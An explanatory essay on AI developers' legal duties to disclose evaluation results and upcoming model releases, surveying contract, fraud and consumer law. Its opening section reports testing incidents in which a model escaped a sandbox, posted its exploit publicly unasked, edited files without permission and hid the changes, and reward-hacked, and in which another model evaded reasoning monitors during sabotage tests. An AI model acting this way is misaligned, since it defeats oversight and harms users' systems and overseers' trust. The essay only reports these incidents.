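# Duties of AI developers to disclose evaluation results and upcoming releases

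## What do AI developers know that customers and regulators do not?

A duty to disclose is a legal obligation to volunteer a fact that the other side has not asked about. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train AI models, test them and use them internally before selling access to them, so their staff learn things that outsiders cannot easily check. Testers may find that a model can break into well-defended computers. A much better model may be weeks from release while the sales team still signs year-long contracts for the old one. Whether the company must disclose such facts, and to whom, depends on bodies of law that developed separately: contract and consumer law, securities law, and a few recent statutes on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

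Economists call this gap an information asymmetry, and AI is not the first industry to have one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives the example of energy companies, which learned a good deal about their effect on the climate but did not fully share it with policymakers or the public.

### From training to release

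Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the gap. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and described how it was made in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards (some companies call it a model card). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 240 pages long, and in it the company is unusually frank about what it missed.

Anthropic's engineers save and test copies of a model, called snapshots, while it is still being trained. Early signs suggested that Mythos Preview had very strong general abilities, but only the company's staff had this information. Their monitoring had also detected some reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by methods its designers did not intend, but even they could not tell whether it would carry over to real work.

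Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example by attacking computer systems or helping to make weapons. Some are automated and some require human participants. In one trial, Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios with a model's help, assessed how feasible the plans were, and found critical flaws in every one. The participants used a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, so customers could not have repeated the trial on the product. The cybersecurity results were more alarming because the model could, on its own, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers.

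A developer's knowledge of a model is now often a judgement rather than a number. Mythos Preview scored at or near the top of many of the tests with clear scores, so Anthropic leaned on trends across models and its staff's impressions, and conceded that its conclusions rested increasingly on subjective judgement. A rule requiring developers to disclose "the result" would have to account for such judgements.

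On 24 February 2026 Anthropic opened an early version of a model to its employees. This was an internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that earlier writers reserved it for systems that only the developing organisation can use. They count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or the generation of training data, even if customers can use the same model. There is a case for the wider definition, because a model can go on writing its developer's code after it goes on sale, and its release doesn't let outsiders see any more of that work.

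Before that internal release in February, Anthropic held a model back for 24 hours, for the first time, while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no sign of coherent goals at odds with the company's, and research leadership approved the release. The worst behaviour appeared later, when the model was in use. Staff observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed-off computer and get a message to the researcher in charge. It did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. In another, it edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history. Anthropic wrote that it had not been aware of this level of risk when it first deployed these versions internally.

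Some pilot users outside the company also had early versions, but they would have learned little about conduct this rare just from using them. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. Only someone who can screen millions of transcripts is likely to notice them.

Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks involving cyberattacks, loss of control, weapons and manipulation. (The federal testing body in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the twice-renamed US AI Safety Institute, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).) These testers knew more about the model than any ordinary customer did, but they may not have been free to share what they knew. Bommasani and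 colleagues want the public to know how much access an outside tester had, whether the developer paid for the work, and what limits on publishing the tester accepted.

The public normally learns what a developer knows about a model when the model is released. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview 42 days after the model's first internal use, but kept the model off general sale. Only partners who maintain important software received it, for security work. During those 42 days, other customers kept signing up for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous frontier model.

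OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own safety framework, but left the detailed test results for the system card at launch. That day OpenAI also listed monitoring of Astra's written reasoning among the model's safeguards. Astra launched two days later to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, was less likely to put incriminating information there, and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

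Publishing a system card only partly closes the gap between what developers and outsiders know. Readers have to take most of it on trust, because checking it would require access to the model and the systems around it. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can later be used against its author. As a remedy already in use, they cite a 2026 joint risk assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models.

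### A flaw in today's model, or news of tomorrow's

In this history, developers repeatedly know two kinds of facts that customers and regulators do not: test results for models already on sale or in internal use, and the existence, abilities and release dates of upcoming models.

A test result describes the model the customer is using. If that model sometimes wrecks files or hides its tracks, it had that flaw when it was sold, and the flaw may persist, unknown to the buyer, for as long as the model is in service. News of a successor lowers the old model's value without changing how well it works, and everyone learns the news on release day. Until then, the release is a plan that may change, whereas a test result reports something that has already happened. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several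 weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

The same finding can be an evaluation result to one group and information about an upcoming release to another. In March 2026, the hacking ability of Mythos Preview was a test result about a model in use for the Anthropic engineers who worked with it every day, but a fact about a model that might come next for a company about to buy a year of Opus 4.6.

Lawyers and economists are interested in unpriced facts, which one side of a deal knows and the price does not reflect. Suppose a law firm is about to pay $600,000 for a year's access to a developer's best model. The developer's sales team knows that a model with half the error rate will go on sale in six weeks at the same price, and that the contract does not allow the firm to switch. If the firm knew this, it would buy two months for $100,000 and then move to the new model, or ask for a discount on the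 year. Everybody in this market expects new models to keep coming, so the $600,000 presumably reflects some of that expectation already, but it does not reflect the news that this particular model is coming so soon.

### Who would want to know

Customers, investors, regulators and the public would all like to have these facts, for different reasons. The law firm wants a fair bargain. It needs the fact before it signs, and if the seller wrongly kept quiet, the natural remedy is to undo the deal or return part of the price. An investor cares about a fact in so far as it changes what the company is worth. Regulators want to prevent harm, or to learn whether their rules work, and a confidential report may serve them perfectly well. (A government can also be a customer, as Bommasani and colleagues note, and then it needs the same information as any other buyer.)

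Suppose that criminals use a model to attack a hospital that has never done business with the model's developer. Even if the developer had told every customer everything it knew about the model's hacking ability before they signed a contract, the hospital would have been no safer. A confidential report to a government agency would have helped only if the agency had acted on it. Unlike a dissatisfied customer, the hospital cannot cancel a contract, get a refund or switch to another developer. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that once developers deploy AI systems widely, individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of the effects on society.

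A developer can satisfy a duty to one audience without informing the others. For example, government testers had examined Mythos Preview before April, but this didn't help anyone choosing a Claude subscription in March.

Not every audience needs the same level of detail. Charnock and colleagues would give the public a high-level summary of internal deployments and send the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted third parties, because a precise account of the safeguards might help an attacker and early news of a new training run might help a competitor. Bommasani and colleagues lean further towards publication, noting that journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to identify the harm a technology does. The two positions are closer than they sound on test results, because a developer can announce that a model finds zero-day vulnerabilities without publishing the vulnerabilities.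 Upcoming releases are harder to disclose in part, since what a competitor wants to know is often just that a model is nearly ready.

### Where American law starts

According to a Reuters explainer that CNA ran in September 2026, companies in the United States generally do not have to tell the public or regulators when a model deceives its users, evades restrictions or gets into other people's computers. Federal law contains no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm, even if a developer finds them in its own testing.

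Other events can trigger a duty to disclose, but most of these duties serve one audience. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems. If testers see a model deceive them in the laboratory, but no data is stolen, investors are unaffected and no consumer is harmed, these rules may well not apply.

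California, New York and the European Union have laws that require developers to report some of their risk assessments and incidents. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported in late September that senators had proposed disclosure requirements for the FTC to enforce. By mid-October, Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The safety accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December.

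One of three frontier AI bills now before Congress would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, this practice gives federal officials, but not customers, advance notice of some models, although no act of Congress requires developers to provide it.

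A developer may have a duty to disclose its evaluation results but not its upcoming releases, or the reverse, and the answer may differ for each of the four audiences. For customers, this raises the older question of when the law requires any seller to tell a buyer what it knows. For all four audiences, there is also the question of how much a developer must disclose once it has a duty.

| Audience | A test result about a model in use | A model still to come |
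|---|---|---|
| Customers | Must a developer tell customers about a dangerous test result? | Must a developer tell customers that a better model is coming? |
| Investors | What must a developer tell investors? | Who may trade on an unreleased model? |
| Regulators | Which test results and incidents must be reported to governments? | Must governments be told about a model before it is released? |
| The public | Which test results and incidents must be published? | What have developers disclosed, and how quickly? |
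| All four | Does a duty to disclose discourage research and testing? | What may a developer keep secret, and can disclosure be compelled? |

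## When does the law make a seller tell a buyer what it knows?

The best-known American decision on staying silent in a bargain is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1817 ruling in *Laidlaw v. Organ*, in which the silent party was the buyer, Hector Organ. On the evening of 18 February 1815, Organ was in New Orleans, bargaining with the merchants Peter Laidlaw & Co. over 111 hogsheads of tobacco. People in the city thought the United States and Britain were still at war. That night three men returned from the British fleet with news that negotiators had signed a peace treaty at Ghent. One man's brother, who had a one-third share in the profits of the tobacco deal, told Organ. Soon after sunrise on Sunday, Organ called on Francis Girault, a partner in the Laidlaw firm, who had not heard the news.

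Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price of tobacco. The trial record contained no evidence that Organ had said anything to mislead him, and the sellers' lawyer later told the Court that Organ had not answered. Organ bought the tobacco for $7,544.69. A handbill announcing the peace came out at eight o'clock the same morning, and the price of tobacco rose by 30 to 50 per cent, or about $2,300 to $3,800 on Organ's purchase. On Monday the firm promised Organ an invoice, then changed its mind and took the tobacco back by force. Organ sued, and the trial judge instructed the jury to find for him.

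Chief Justice John Marshall disposed of the appeal in two paragraphs. Organ had no duty to volunteer the news, because it would be hard to keep the opposite rule within limits "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties". But neither side may say or do anything that tends to trick the other. Whether Organ had done so was a question for the jury, so the Court threw out the judgment in his favour and ordered a new trial. Lawyers often cite the case as a clean win for silence, which it wasn't. (The one-sentence summary printed above the opinion also has the buyer and the seller the wrong way round.)

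Charles Ingersoll, for the sellers, argued that Organ's silence in response to Girault's direct question was as deceptive as a lie. Francis Scott Key, for Organ, replied that Girault had given up any right to an answer by not insisting on one. Marshall did not decide which argument was right.

Organ kept back news about the market, not a defect in the tobacco. A footnote to the case translates the French jurist Robert Joseph Pothier, who thought this distinction mattered a great deal. Pothier believed a seller should reveal every defect he knows of in what he sells, though he admitted that French courts seldom enforced this. For circumstances outside the goods themselves, he used Cicero's example of a merchant who reaches Rhodes with corn during a shortage and knows that many more corn ships are close behind. Pothier wrote that no court would hear the buyers' complaint, but he could not reconcile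 the merchant's silence with good conscience if corn selling for 100 livres that day was certain to sell for 20 two days later.

A sales team that signs year-long contracts six weeks before a better model goes on sale is in nearly the same position as the corn merchant. Withholding a dangerous test result for a model already on sale is more like not mentioning that the corn is rotten. In one respect, silence is harder to defend in both AI cases than in the tobacco case. Girault could have learned of the peace by getting up earlier or knowing the right people, but a customer, however diligent, can't see a developer's internal test results or release calendar. *Laidlaw* therefore protects a developer less than it seems to. A Maine court later said that the decision went "as far as moral principles will justify", and economists have since offered reasons for letting people profit from what they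 know.

### Silence, half-truths and concealment

Courts still begin from the rule that a party to a bargain may keep quiet. The standard example is *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank* (Massachusetts, 1942), in which a bank sold a house that it allegedly knew was infested with termites, and the buyer had no easy way to tell. The court dismissed his claim. It said the law "cannot provide special rules for termites" and saw no way to base a seller's liability on how likely each kind of defect was to exist or be discovered.

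The bank's silence was a pure omission, because the bank had said nothing that its silence made misleading. If it had told the buyer that an exterminator treated the house last year, without adding that the treatment failed, that would have been a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The remaining category is active concealment, in which the seller takes steps to stop the buyer from finding out. In an example from a contracts lecture on the captioning site Amara, a homeowner moves heavy furniture over termite damage in the floor before buyers visit. The law treats this as if he had told them that the house never had termites.

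Almost every legal system punishes half-truths and active concealment. Legal systems disagree mainly about pure omissions, and American lawyers usually look in two Restatements for the exceptions that require disclosure. Restatements are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. They bind nobody until a court adopts them, but courts often do. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 161* (1981) treats silence in certain cases as an assertion that the undisclosed fact does not exist, and the misled party can then usually escape from the contract. Section 551 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) has an overlapping list of cases in which silence can make a party liable for damages.

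| When a party must speak | Where the rule is | Example from software |
|---|---|---|
| The other side has a relation of trust with it | Contracts § 161(d); Torts § 551(2)(a) | A hospital pays a software house to advise it on what to buy, and the adviser knows that its own package doesn't meet the hospital's needs. |
| Its own statement is partial or ambiguous and would mislead | Torts § 551(2)(b) | A vendor boasts of passing a security audit that examined only the login page. |
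| Its earlier statement has turned out to be untrue | Contracts § 161(a); Torts § 551(2)(c) | A vendor says in March that a program runs on the buyer's servers and learns in April, before anyone signs, that it doesn't. |
| It made a false statement without expecting anyone to act on it, and now sees that the other side will | Torts § 551(2)(d) | An engineer guesses over lunch that a database can hold a billion records, then discovers that it can't and that his listener is about to order it for that reason. |
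| The other side misunderstands the document | Contracts § 161(c) | A buyer believes that a licence covers all its offices, and the vendor knows that the text covers one. |
| The other side is wrong about something basic to the deal | Contracts § 161(b); Torts § 551(2)(e) | A vendor sells a year of an online service that it has decided to shut down next week. |

The exception in the last row is broad enough that it could undo the general rule, so both Restatements limit it. In contract law, silence about a buyer's mistaken basic assumption counts against the seller only if it falls short of good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing. To recover damages, a mistaken buyer must have had reason to expect disclosure because of the relationship, the customs of the trade or other objective circumstances. The official comments to section 551 narrow the exception further by distinguishing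 basic facts, which it covers, from facts that are only material. A material fact would matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to buy. A basic fact is part of the substance of what the parties are trading, so many material facts are not basic.

On this approach the vendor in the last row has to speak, because the buyer of a year's service is getting only a week of it. A buyer has a much harder case if the service will work all year but look dated by spring. The comments to section 161 also require less disclosure from buyers than from sellers, because a buyer ordinarily need not reveal that the property is worth more than its owner thinks. That fits Organ's case, and it is another reason to be careful about applying his victory on the point of law to sellers.

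### California's four situations

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where courts recognize four situations in which failure to disclose a fact can amount to fraud. A state appeal court listed them in *LiMandri v. Judkins* (1997). They arise when the seller is the buyer's fiduciary (someone who must put the buyer's interests first), has exclusive knowledge of material facts that the buyer does not know and cannot reasonably discover, actively conceals a material fact, or makes a partial statement that misleads.

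Justice Corrigan (2024), in *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*, restated the list for the California Supreme Court and included duties imposed by statute alongside the four. A frontier AI law might not give customers such a duty to rely on, because a duty to report to a state agency isn't obviously a duty to tell the customer.

Ordinary sales seldom involve a relation of trust, but half-truths are easier to find. In *Gutierrez v. CarMax* (2018), the used-car dealer CarMax had made statements about a car's brakes and lights without mentioning a safety recall that affected both. The appeal court held that this partial account created a duty to mention the recall.

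Exclusive knowledge sounds most like an AI developer's situation, but courts disagree about how exclusive the knowledge must be. Buyers argue that it is enough for the seller to know more than they do. When that argument came up in *Hodsdon v. Mars, Inc*, a chocolate case before the federal appeals court for the western states, Judge Tashima (2018) thought the stricter reading was probably right but did not have to decide. In an earlier case against the clothing chain Gap, a state court found that any quality issues with the goods in Gap's factory stores were not within the company's exclusive knowledge. If an AI developer reports a flaw on page 187 of a system card, it could similarly argue that the fact was reasonably accessible to anyone who looked. It is unclear whether a judge would expect an ordinary subscriber to read that far.

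Besides a duty to speak, a buyer claiming fraud must prove that the seller intentionally hid the fact in order to defraud, that the buyer did not know it and would have acted differently if it had, and that the concealment caused a loss. Corrigan added that where the claim depends on the seller's exclusive knowledge, the complaint must state what the seller left out, that the seller knew it mattered, why the buyer couldn't discover it, and roughly when the seller should have disclosed it. These details are hard to supply without access to the seller's files, so a customer will probably need a leak, a government report or the developer's own later system card before it can sue.

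The buyer must also have dealt directly with the seller. In Corrigan, the court repeated a statement from *Bigler-Engler v. Breg* (2017) that a transaction giving rise to the duty must come from direct dealings, and cannot arise "between the defendant and the public at large". Many people use a model without dealing with its developer, for example through a bank's chatbot or their employer's software. Marcus, in *The Duty of Manufacturers to Consumers Under California Fraudulent Concealment Law*, argues that lawyers read too much into *Bigler-Engler*. On her account, it left standing a number of precedents under which manufacturers owe a duty of disclosure to consumers they never dealt with directly, especially where safety is at stake.

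A dispute over Nissan transmissions gives her position some support. A state appeal court let car buyers pursue a concealment claim against Nissan although they had bought from a dealer, because they alleged that Nissan gave the warranty and that the dealer acted as its agent. The state Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, waited for its own ruling in the Uber case and then dismissed the review on 18 December 2024, according to GMSR's *Dhital v. Nissan North America, Inc*. A cloud company that resells a developer's model is arguably in the dealer's position, so its customers might have a similar claim against the developer. That reasoning does not extend to a hospital that criminals attack with the model, because the hospital never bought anything.

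### Which defects count?

Robert Hodsdon sued Mars under California's consumer protection statutes because its chocolate labels did not disclose that child and slave labour might have gone into the cocoa. He said that he would have paid less for the chocolate, or not bought it, if they had. Judge Tashima rejected the claim, although he assumed that the information was material to consumers and called the labour practices reprehensible.

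Tashima relied on a requirement he drew from two state decisions about computers. In *Collins v. eMachines* (2011) a faulty chip corrupted data on customers' hard drives, and in *Rutledge v. Hewlett-Packard* (2015) laptop screens dimmed and went dark. As Tashima read them, a buyer who complains of an omission must show that the fact was material, that the defect was central to the product's function, and that one of the four *LiMandri* situations applied. The origin of the cocoa failed the second test. Unlike a screen that goes dark, which is useless to every buyer, it was not a physical defect, and the chocolate still worked as chocolate. Hodsdon said that he personally had no use for a product tainted by slavery, but the court would not define a product's function by the preferences of some of its buyers.

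In an older line of federal cases, the duty to disclose depends on safety. In *Wilson v. Hewlett-Packard* (2012), the same appeals court held that a buyer who relies on a pure omission must allege an unreasonable safety hazard. Tashima conceded that the newer state decisions cast doubt on this as a universal rule, but he left open the possibility that a buyer who can't show a central defect could still succeed by showing a dangerous one. Safety also matters after a warranty expires. In 2022 the court ruled for Apple in a dispute over laptops. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2022) summarises the ruling as holding that a maker has no duty to disclose defects beyond the warranty period unless it has misrepresented something or the defect is unreasonably unsafe. The Chamber had filed a brief asking for that result.

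These rules are less settled than they look. In the chocolate case, a federal court predicted how California's courts would rule, and those courts are free to disagree. The central-function requirement comes from cases of pure omission under consumer statutes, and Tashima distinguished the CarMax decision because the dealer there had said something misleading. The requirement is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which people buy to write code, draft letters and plan holidays. A model that deletes a user's files once in ten thousand sessions is unlike both the dark screen and the chocolate. Buyers who sued Intel over security flaws in its processors had a similar difficulty.

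### Facts that the seller learns after the sale

Developers keep testing a model after customers have signed up for it, so they learn much of what they know while those customers are already under contract. The Uber case concerns silence during an existing contract, specifically silence about a launch.

Michael Rattagan, a business lawyer in Buenos Aires, was the registered legal representative in Argentina for two Uber subsidiaries. City officials had warned the company not to start its ride service there until its drivers and cars met local rules. Uber started anyway in April 2016, and according to Rattagan, its staff deliberately hid the plan from him while he was still registering the local companies. He learned of the launch "through an email blast", like everyone else. Protesters surrounded his office, police raided it, and a year later prosecutors charged him with aggravated tax evasion.

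Uber relied partly on the economic loss rule. Under this rule, people who lose only money when a contract goes wrong must normally sue on the contract, where damages are limited to what the parties could foresee, rather than in tort, the law of civil wrongs, where punitive damages are possible. Corrigan held that the rule doesn't protect deliberate fraud, and that concealment is as blameworthy as lying. But the buyer must be able to prove the fraud, including the duty to speak, without relying on the contract's terms, and the silence must have exposed the buyer to a risk of harm beyond what both sides reasonably had in mind when they signed. The court assumed Rattagan's allegations were true and left the federal courts to decide whether they were sufficient.

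For nearly 12 years Dana Corp. supplied Robinson Helicopter with clutches that failed 0.03 per cent of the time. Dana then changed its grinding process without telling Robinson, and the failure rate for the new clutches rose to 9.86 per cent. Dana still certified with every delivery that the parts met the approved specification. No helicopter crashed, and Robinson lost only money, but it recovered damages for fraud because Dana had lied about the parts and exposed it to lawsuits and regulatory penalties if a helicopter did crash. A software company that changes the model behind a subscription while certifying that nothing has changed would run the same risk of liability for fraud.

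Corrigan also gave a hypothetical that fits AI testing well. A seller delivers a product under warranty and only later discovers a hidden defect. Keeping quiet can be fraud if the seller knows that the defect threatens serious harm of a kind the parties never contemplated, and that the buyer can't reasonably discover it. It probably isn't fraud if the defect threatens only the sort of disappointment the warranty was meant to deal with. A customer who learns in month three that its model can leak confidential files could use this reasoning to argue fraud. The argument is much weaker for a customer who learns that a cheaper model came out in month three, since overpaying is the kind of risk that people sign contracts to deal with.

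The law firm Holland & Knight's *Commercial Parties, Transactional Lawyers and Litigators Beware* (2024) warned that the decision expands what many commentators had called a narrow exception, but added that parties can potentially avoid the risk of concealment claims. According to the court, companies can write a duty to disclose into their agreement, with a remedy attached, or one of them can waive disclosure. Courts will generally enforce such a waiver if the party gave it knowingly and voluntarily and the law permits waiver of that duty.

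### Consumer protection in America and Europe

Unlike a private fraud claim, government enforcement often doesn't require proof of intent. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines these as representations, omissions or practices that are likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and that are material, meaning likely to affect what those consumers choose or do. The agency need not show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money.

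The following year, in *International Harvester*, the Commission read "omission" narrowly. The company knew that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors when a farmer opened the tank, and it had said too little about the danger. The Commission declined to call a pure omission deceptive, reasoning that consumers may hold any number of wrong beliefs about a product, and a seller who has done nothing to create them can't be expected to correct them all. Half-truths remained deceptive, and so did silence where the act of selling implies something false, for example that the product is fit for its ordinary use.

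The Commission instead found Harvester's silence unfair, which section 5 also prohibits. Congress later wrote the test for unfairness into the Act. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Dangerous defects meet this test much more easily than bad bargains do. Silence about a model that destroys its users' work might be unfair. A customer who paid full price shortly before a better model came out has also been injured, but the Commission would have a harder time showing that the injury was substantial and that the secrecy had no offsetting benefit.

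Only the Commission can enforce section 5, so a disappointed customer has to sue under state law.

European consumer law bases the duty to disclose on what the buyer needs to know. Under Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), a trader misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs, in context, to make an informed decision, and the omission is likely to lead that consumer to a different decision. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission. The consumer doesn't have to prove that the trader had exclusive knowledge or made a prior statement, and the text doesn't limit the duty to defects. The decisions covered include whether to keep a product as well as whether to buy it.

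The law doesn't require a seller to disclose every useful fact. In *Deroo-Blanquart v. Sony* (2016), a customer complained that Sony had sold him a laptop with pre-installed programs without telling him the price of each one. The EU's Court of Justice held that the missing prices did not prevent an informed decision, because he was buying the laptop and the programs as one product. The national court has to decide what information the average consumer needs, and reasonable people will answer that differently for a release date than for a safety test.

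A 2024 amendment to the directive, which applies from 27 September 2026, prohibits traders from withholding from consumers the fact that an update will make a digital product or service work worse. This practice is on the directive's list of those that are always unfair, so no one has to show that the silence changed anybody's decision. American law has no such list for software, so on paper a consumer in Paris has a better claim than one in San Francisco when a developer knowingly ships a worse model as an update.

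### Business customers and "as is" terms

Businesses will have most of the money at stake in disputes over undisclosed facts, but they get the least help from statute. Article 7 protects only people who buy for purposes outside their trade or profession. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, one of the laws Hodsdon used, covers only individuals who buy for personal, family or household purposes. Companies can in principle sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but in *Linear Technology v. Applied Materials* (2007) an appeal court refused to let a corporation do so over contracts that involved neither the general public nor individual consumers. A law firm that pays $600,000 for a year's access to a model will usually have to rely on its contract and the law of fraud.

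Judges also expect more of business buyers, who can negotiate, hire experts and ask questions. A court may wonder why a company that cared about release dates never asked about them. Business buyers do sometimes win, though. Casebriefs' *Kaloti Enterprises Inc v Kellogg Sales Co* describes a Wisconsin case in which a wholesaler bought Kellogg products to resell to grocery stores. Kellogg had decided to sell directly to that market but took the order without saying so. The trial court dismissed the wholesaler's claim, but the state's Supreme Court revived it because, on the facts alleged, Kellogg knew that the wholesaler was unaware of the change and would not have bought the products if it had known.

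*Kaloti* is unusually close to the problem of the unreleased model. There was nothing wrong with the food, and the sellers withheld their own commercial plan, so on Pothier's division the wholesaler should have lost. But its case was helped because the plan left it with stock that it could not resell as both sides had assumed it would. A subscriber to an outdated model still has a working product. The wholesaler's position looks much more like that of a start-up that has paid in advance to build an application on the old model when the developer is about to launch the same application itself.

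Sellers use contract terms to limit their liability. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, selling goods "as is" normally removes the implied warranties, the promises of basic quality that the law would otherwise add to the sale. Courts disagree about whether the Code applies to software that customers only use online. An "as is" term doesn't allow the seller to deceive anyone about the product's quality. A California appeal court held in *Lingsch v. Savage* (1963) that a seller of property "as is" may still be liable for hiding a defect that the buyer could not see.

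California's Civil Code goes further and makes contracts unenforceable if they exempt a person from responsibility for his own fraud. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state Supreme Court applied that rule to terms that only limit the damages for wilful wrongs, even between two companies. So a clause capping a developer's liability at twelve months' fees should not protect a developer that committed fraud, though it should still apply if the product only disappoints. Consumers have more protection, because any waiver of their rights under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act is void.

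Companies have more freedom to sign rights away. Many commercial agreements contain an anti-reliance clause, in which the buyer says it has not relied on anything outside the written contract. Delaware's courts enforce these clauses between sophisticated parties, but they won't let a seller escape liability for deliberate lies in the contract itself. Such a clause makes it harder for a buyer to claim later that a sales call misled it. Its effect is less clear when the buyer complains only that the seller stayed silent, so good lawyers mention omissions explicitly in the clause.

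General warnings give a seller the weakest protection. AI products come with a notice that they can make mistakes, but if the developer's testers have found that a model falsifies its records, a buyer can't learn that from the notice. A warning that something might go wrong comes close to a half-truth when the seller knows that it already has. A specific disclosure is much safer for the seller because a buyer who has read it can't claim not to have known.

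### A checklist for undisclosed facts

These questions can be asked about any fact that a developer knows and a customer doesn't. They are listed in the order a lawyer would probably want them answered.

1. Who is the customer? A consumer can use Article 7 or the state consumer statutes, while a company mostly has its contract and the law of fraud. In California it also matters whether the customer dealt with the developer, or with someone acting for it.
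2. What has the developer already said? If silence makes an earlier statement misleading, or if the statement has since become untrue, the developer must correct it. Advertisements, system cards and answers on sales calls all count.
3. Did anyone take steps to hide the fact? Deleting a result or redacting a document is active concealment, and the product's central function no longer matters much.
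4. Does a relation of trust or a statute require the developer to tell this particular customer?
5. Could the customer have found out with reasonable effort? If so, a claim based on exclusive knowledge fails.
6. Is the fact about the product or about the market around it? If it is about the product, does it affect the central function or make the product unsafe? If it is about the market, does the customer still get the substance of what it paid for?
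7. Would the fact have changed a reasonable customer's decision, and would people in this trade expect to hear it?
8. When did the developer learn it? After signature, a fraud claim in California needs a duty independent of the contract and a risk that the parties did not have in mind.
9. What does the contract provide? Look for a promise to disclose, a knowing waiver of disclosure, an anti-reliance clause and a cap on damages, and check whether the law allows each of them for this customer.

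## Does a duty to disclose discourage research and testing?

The best-known defence of silence in a bargain is economic. Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, argued that people who deliberately search for information must be able to profit from it, or they will stop searching. Suppose a mining company spends $500,000 surveying ten farms from the air and finds ore that makes one of them worth $2 million more than its owner thinks. If the company had to tell the farmer before making an offer, he would ask for the extra $2 million, and the company would lose the money it spent on the survey. A company that foresaw this would not survey, and the ore would not be found.

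An AI developer can similarly argue that dangerous-capability evaluations cost money, and that a company that must publish every bad result has a reason not to run them.

### Deliberate searches and lucky finds

Kronman accepted a duty to disclose where it was unlikely to discourage people from gathering information. In *Obde v. Schlemeyer* (1960), a Washington State court required the sellers of a house to reveal termites, the opposite of the result in *Swinton*. Homeowners learn about termites by living in the house, whatever the law says, so a duty to tell buyers does not reduce research. According to Borden (2008), *Mistake and Disclosure in a Model of Two-Sided Informational Inputs*, Kronman explained the decision by saying that such a duty was unlikely to leave homeowners knowing too little about their houses. He gave a similar reason for requiring applicants for life or health insurance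 to disclose their illnesses, which they nearly always learn of without searching.

*Laidlaw v. Organ* fits this theory poorly, because Organ heard about the peace through a lucky connection. Kronman answered that Marshall was setting a blanket rule for market news, which traders usually have to search for.

Krawiec and Zeiler (2005), in *Common-Law Disclosure Duties and the Sin of Omission*, tested Kronman's theory against 466 court decisions from more than two centuries. Courts were no more likely to require disclosure of casually acquired information than of information from a deliberate search. They required it significantly more often when the information was casually acquired and the other side lacked equal access to it. So Kronman's distinction is a poor guide to what courts do, at least in the disputes that reach them, though it could still be good policy.

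A right to stay silent also offers little protection if the other side can ask directly. The farmer might say, "Have you found anything under my land?" Saul Levmore, another law professor, concluded in 1982 that such a buyer would need permission to lie. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) makes the same point about sellers: if the law requires a truthful answer to "Did you investigate and get bad news?", a right to silence becomes a duty to disclose as soon as anyone asks. Courts are unlikely to let AI developers lie about their tests. Developers can decline to answer, but a careful customer will then suspect bad results.

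### Why a seller's bad news is different

The mining company is a buyer that has discovered hidden value and can profit only by keeping quiet, whereas a seller that discovers hidden value in its own product can profit by announcing it. A seller wants to hide bad news, and the money it makes by hiding it comes from customers who pay too much. Wonnell (1991), in *The Structure of a General Theory of Nondisclosure*, noted that decisions on silence have often depended on whether the silent party was buying or selling.

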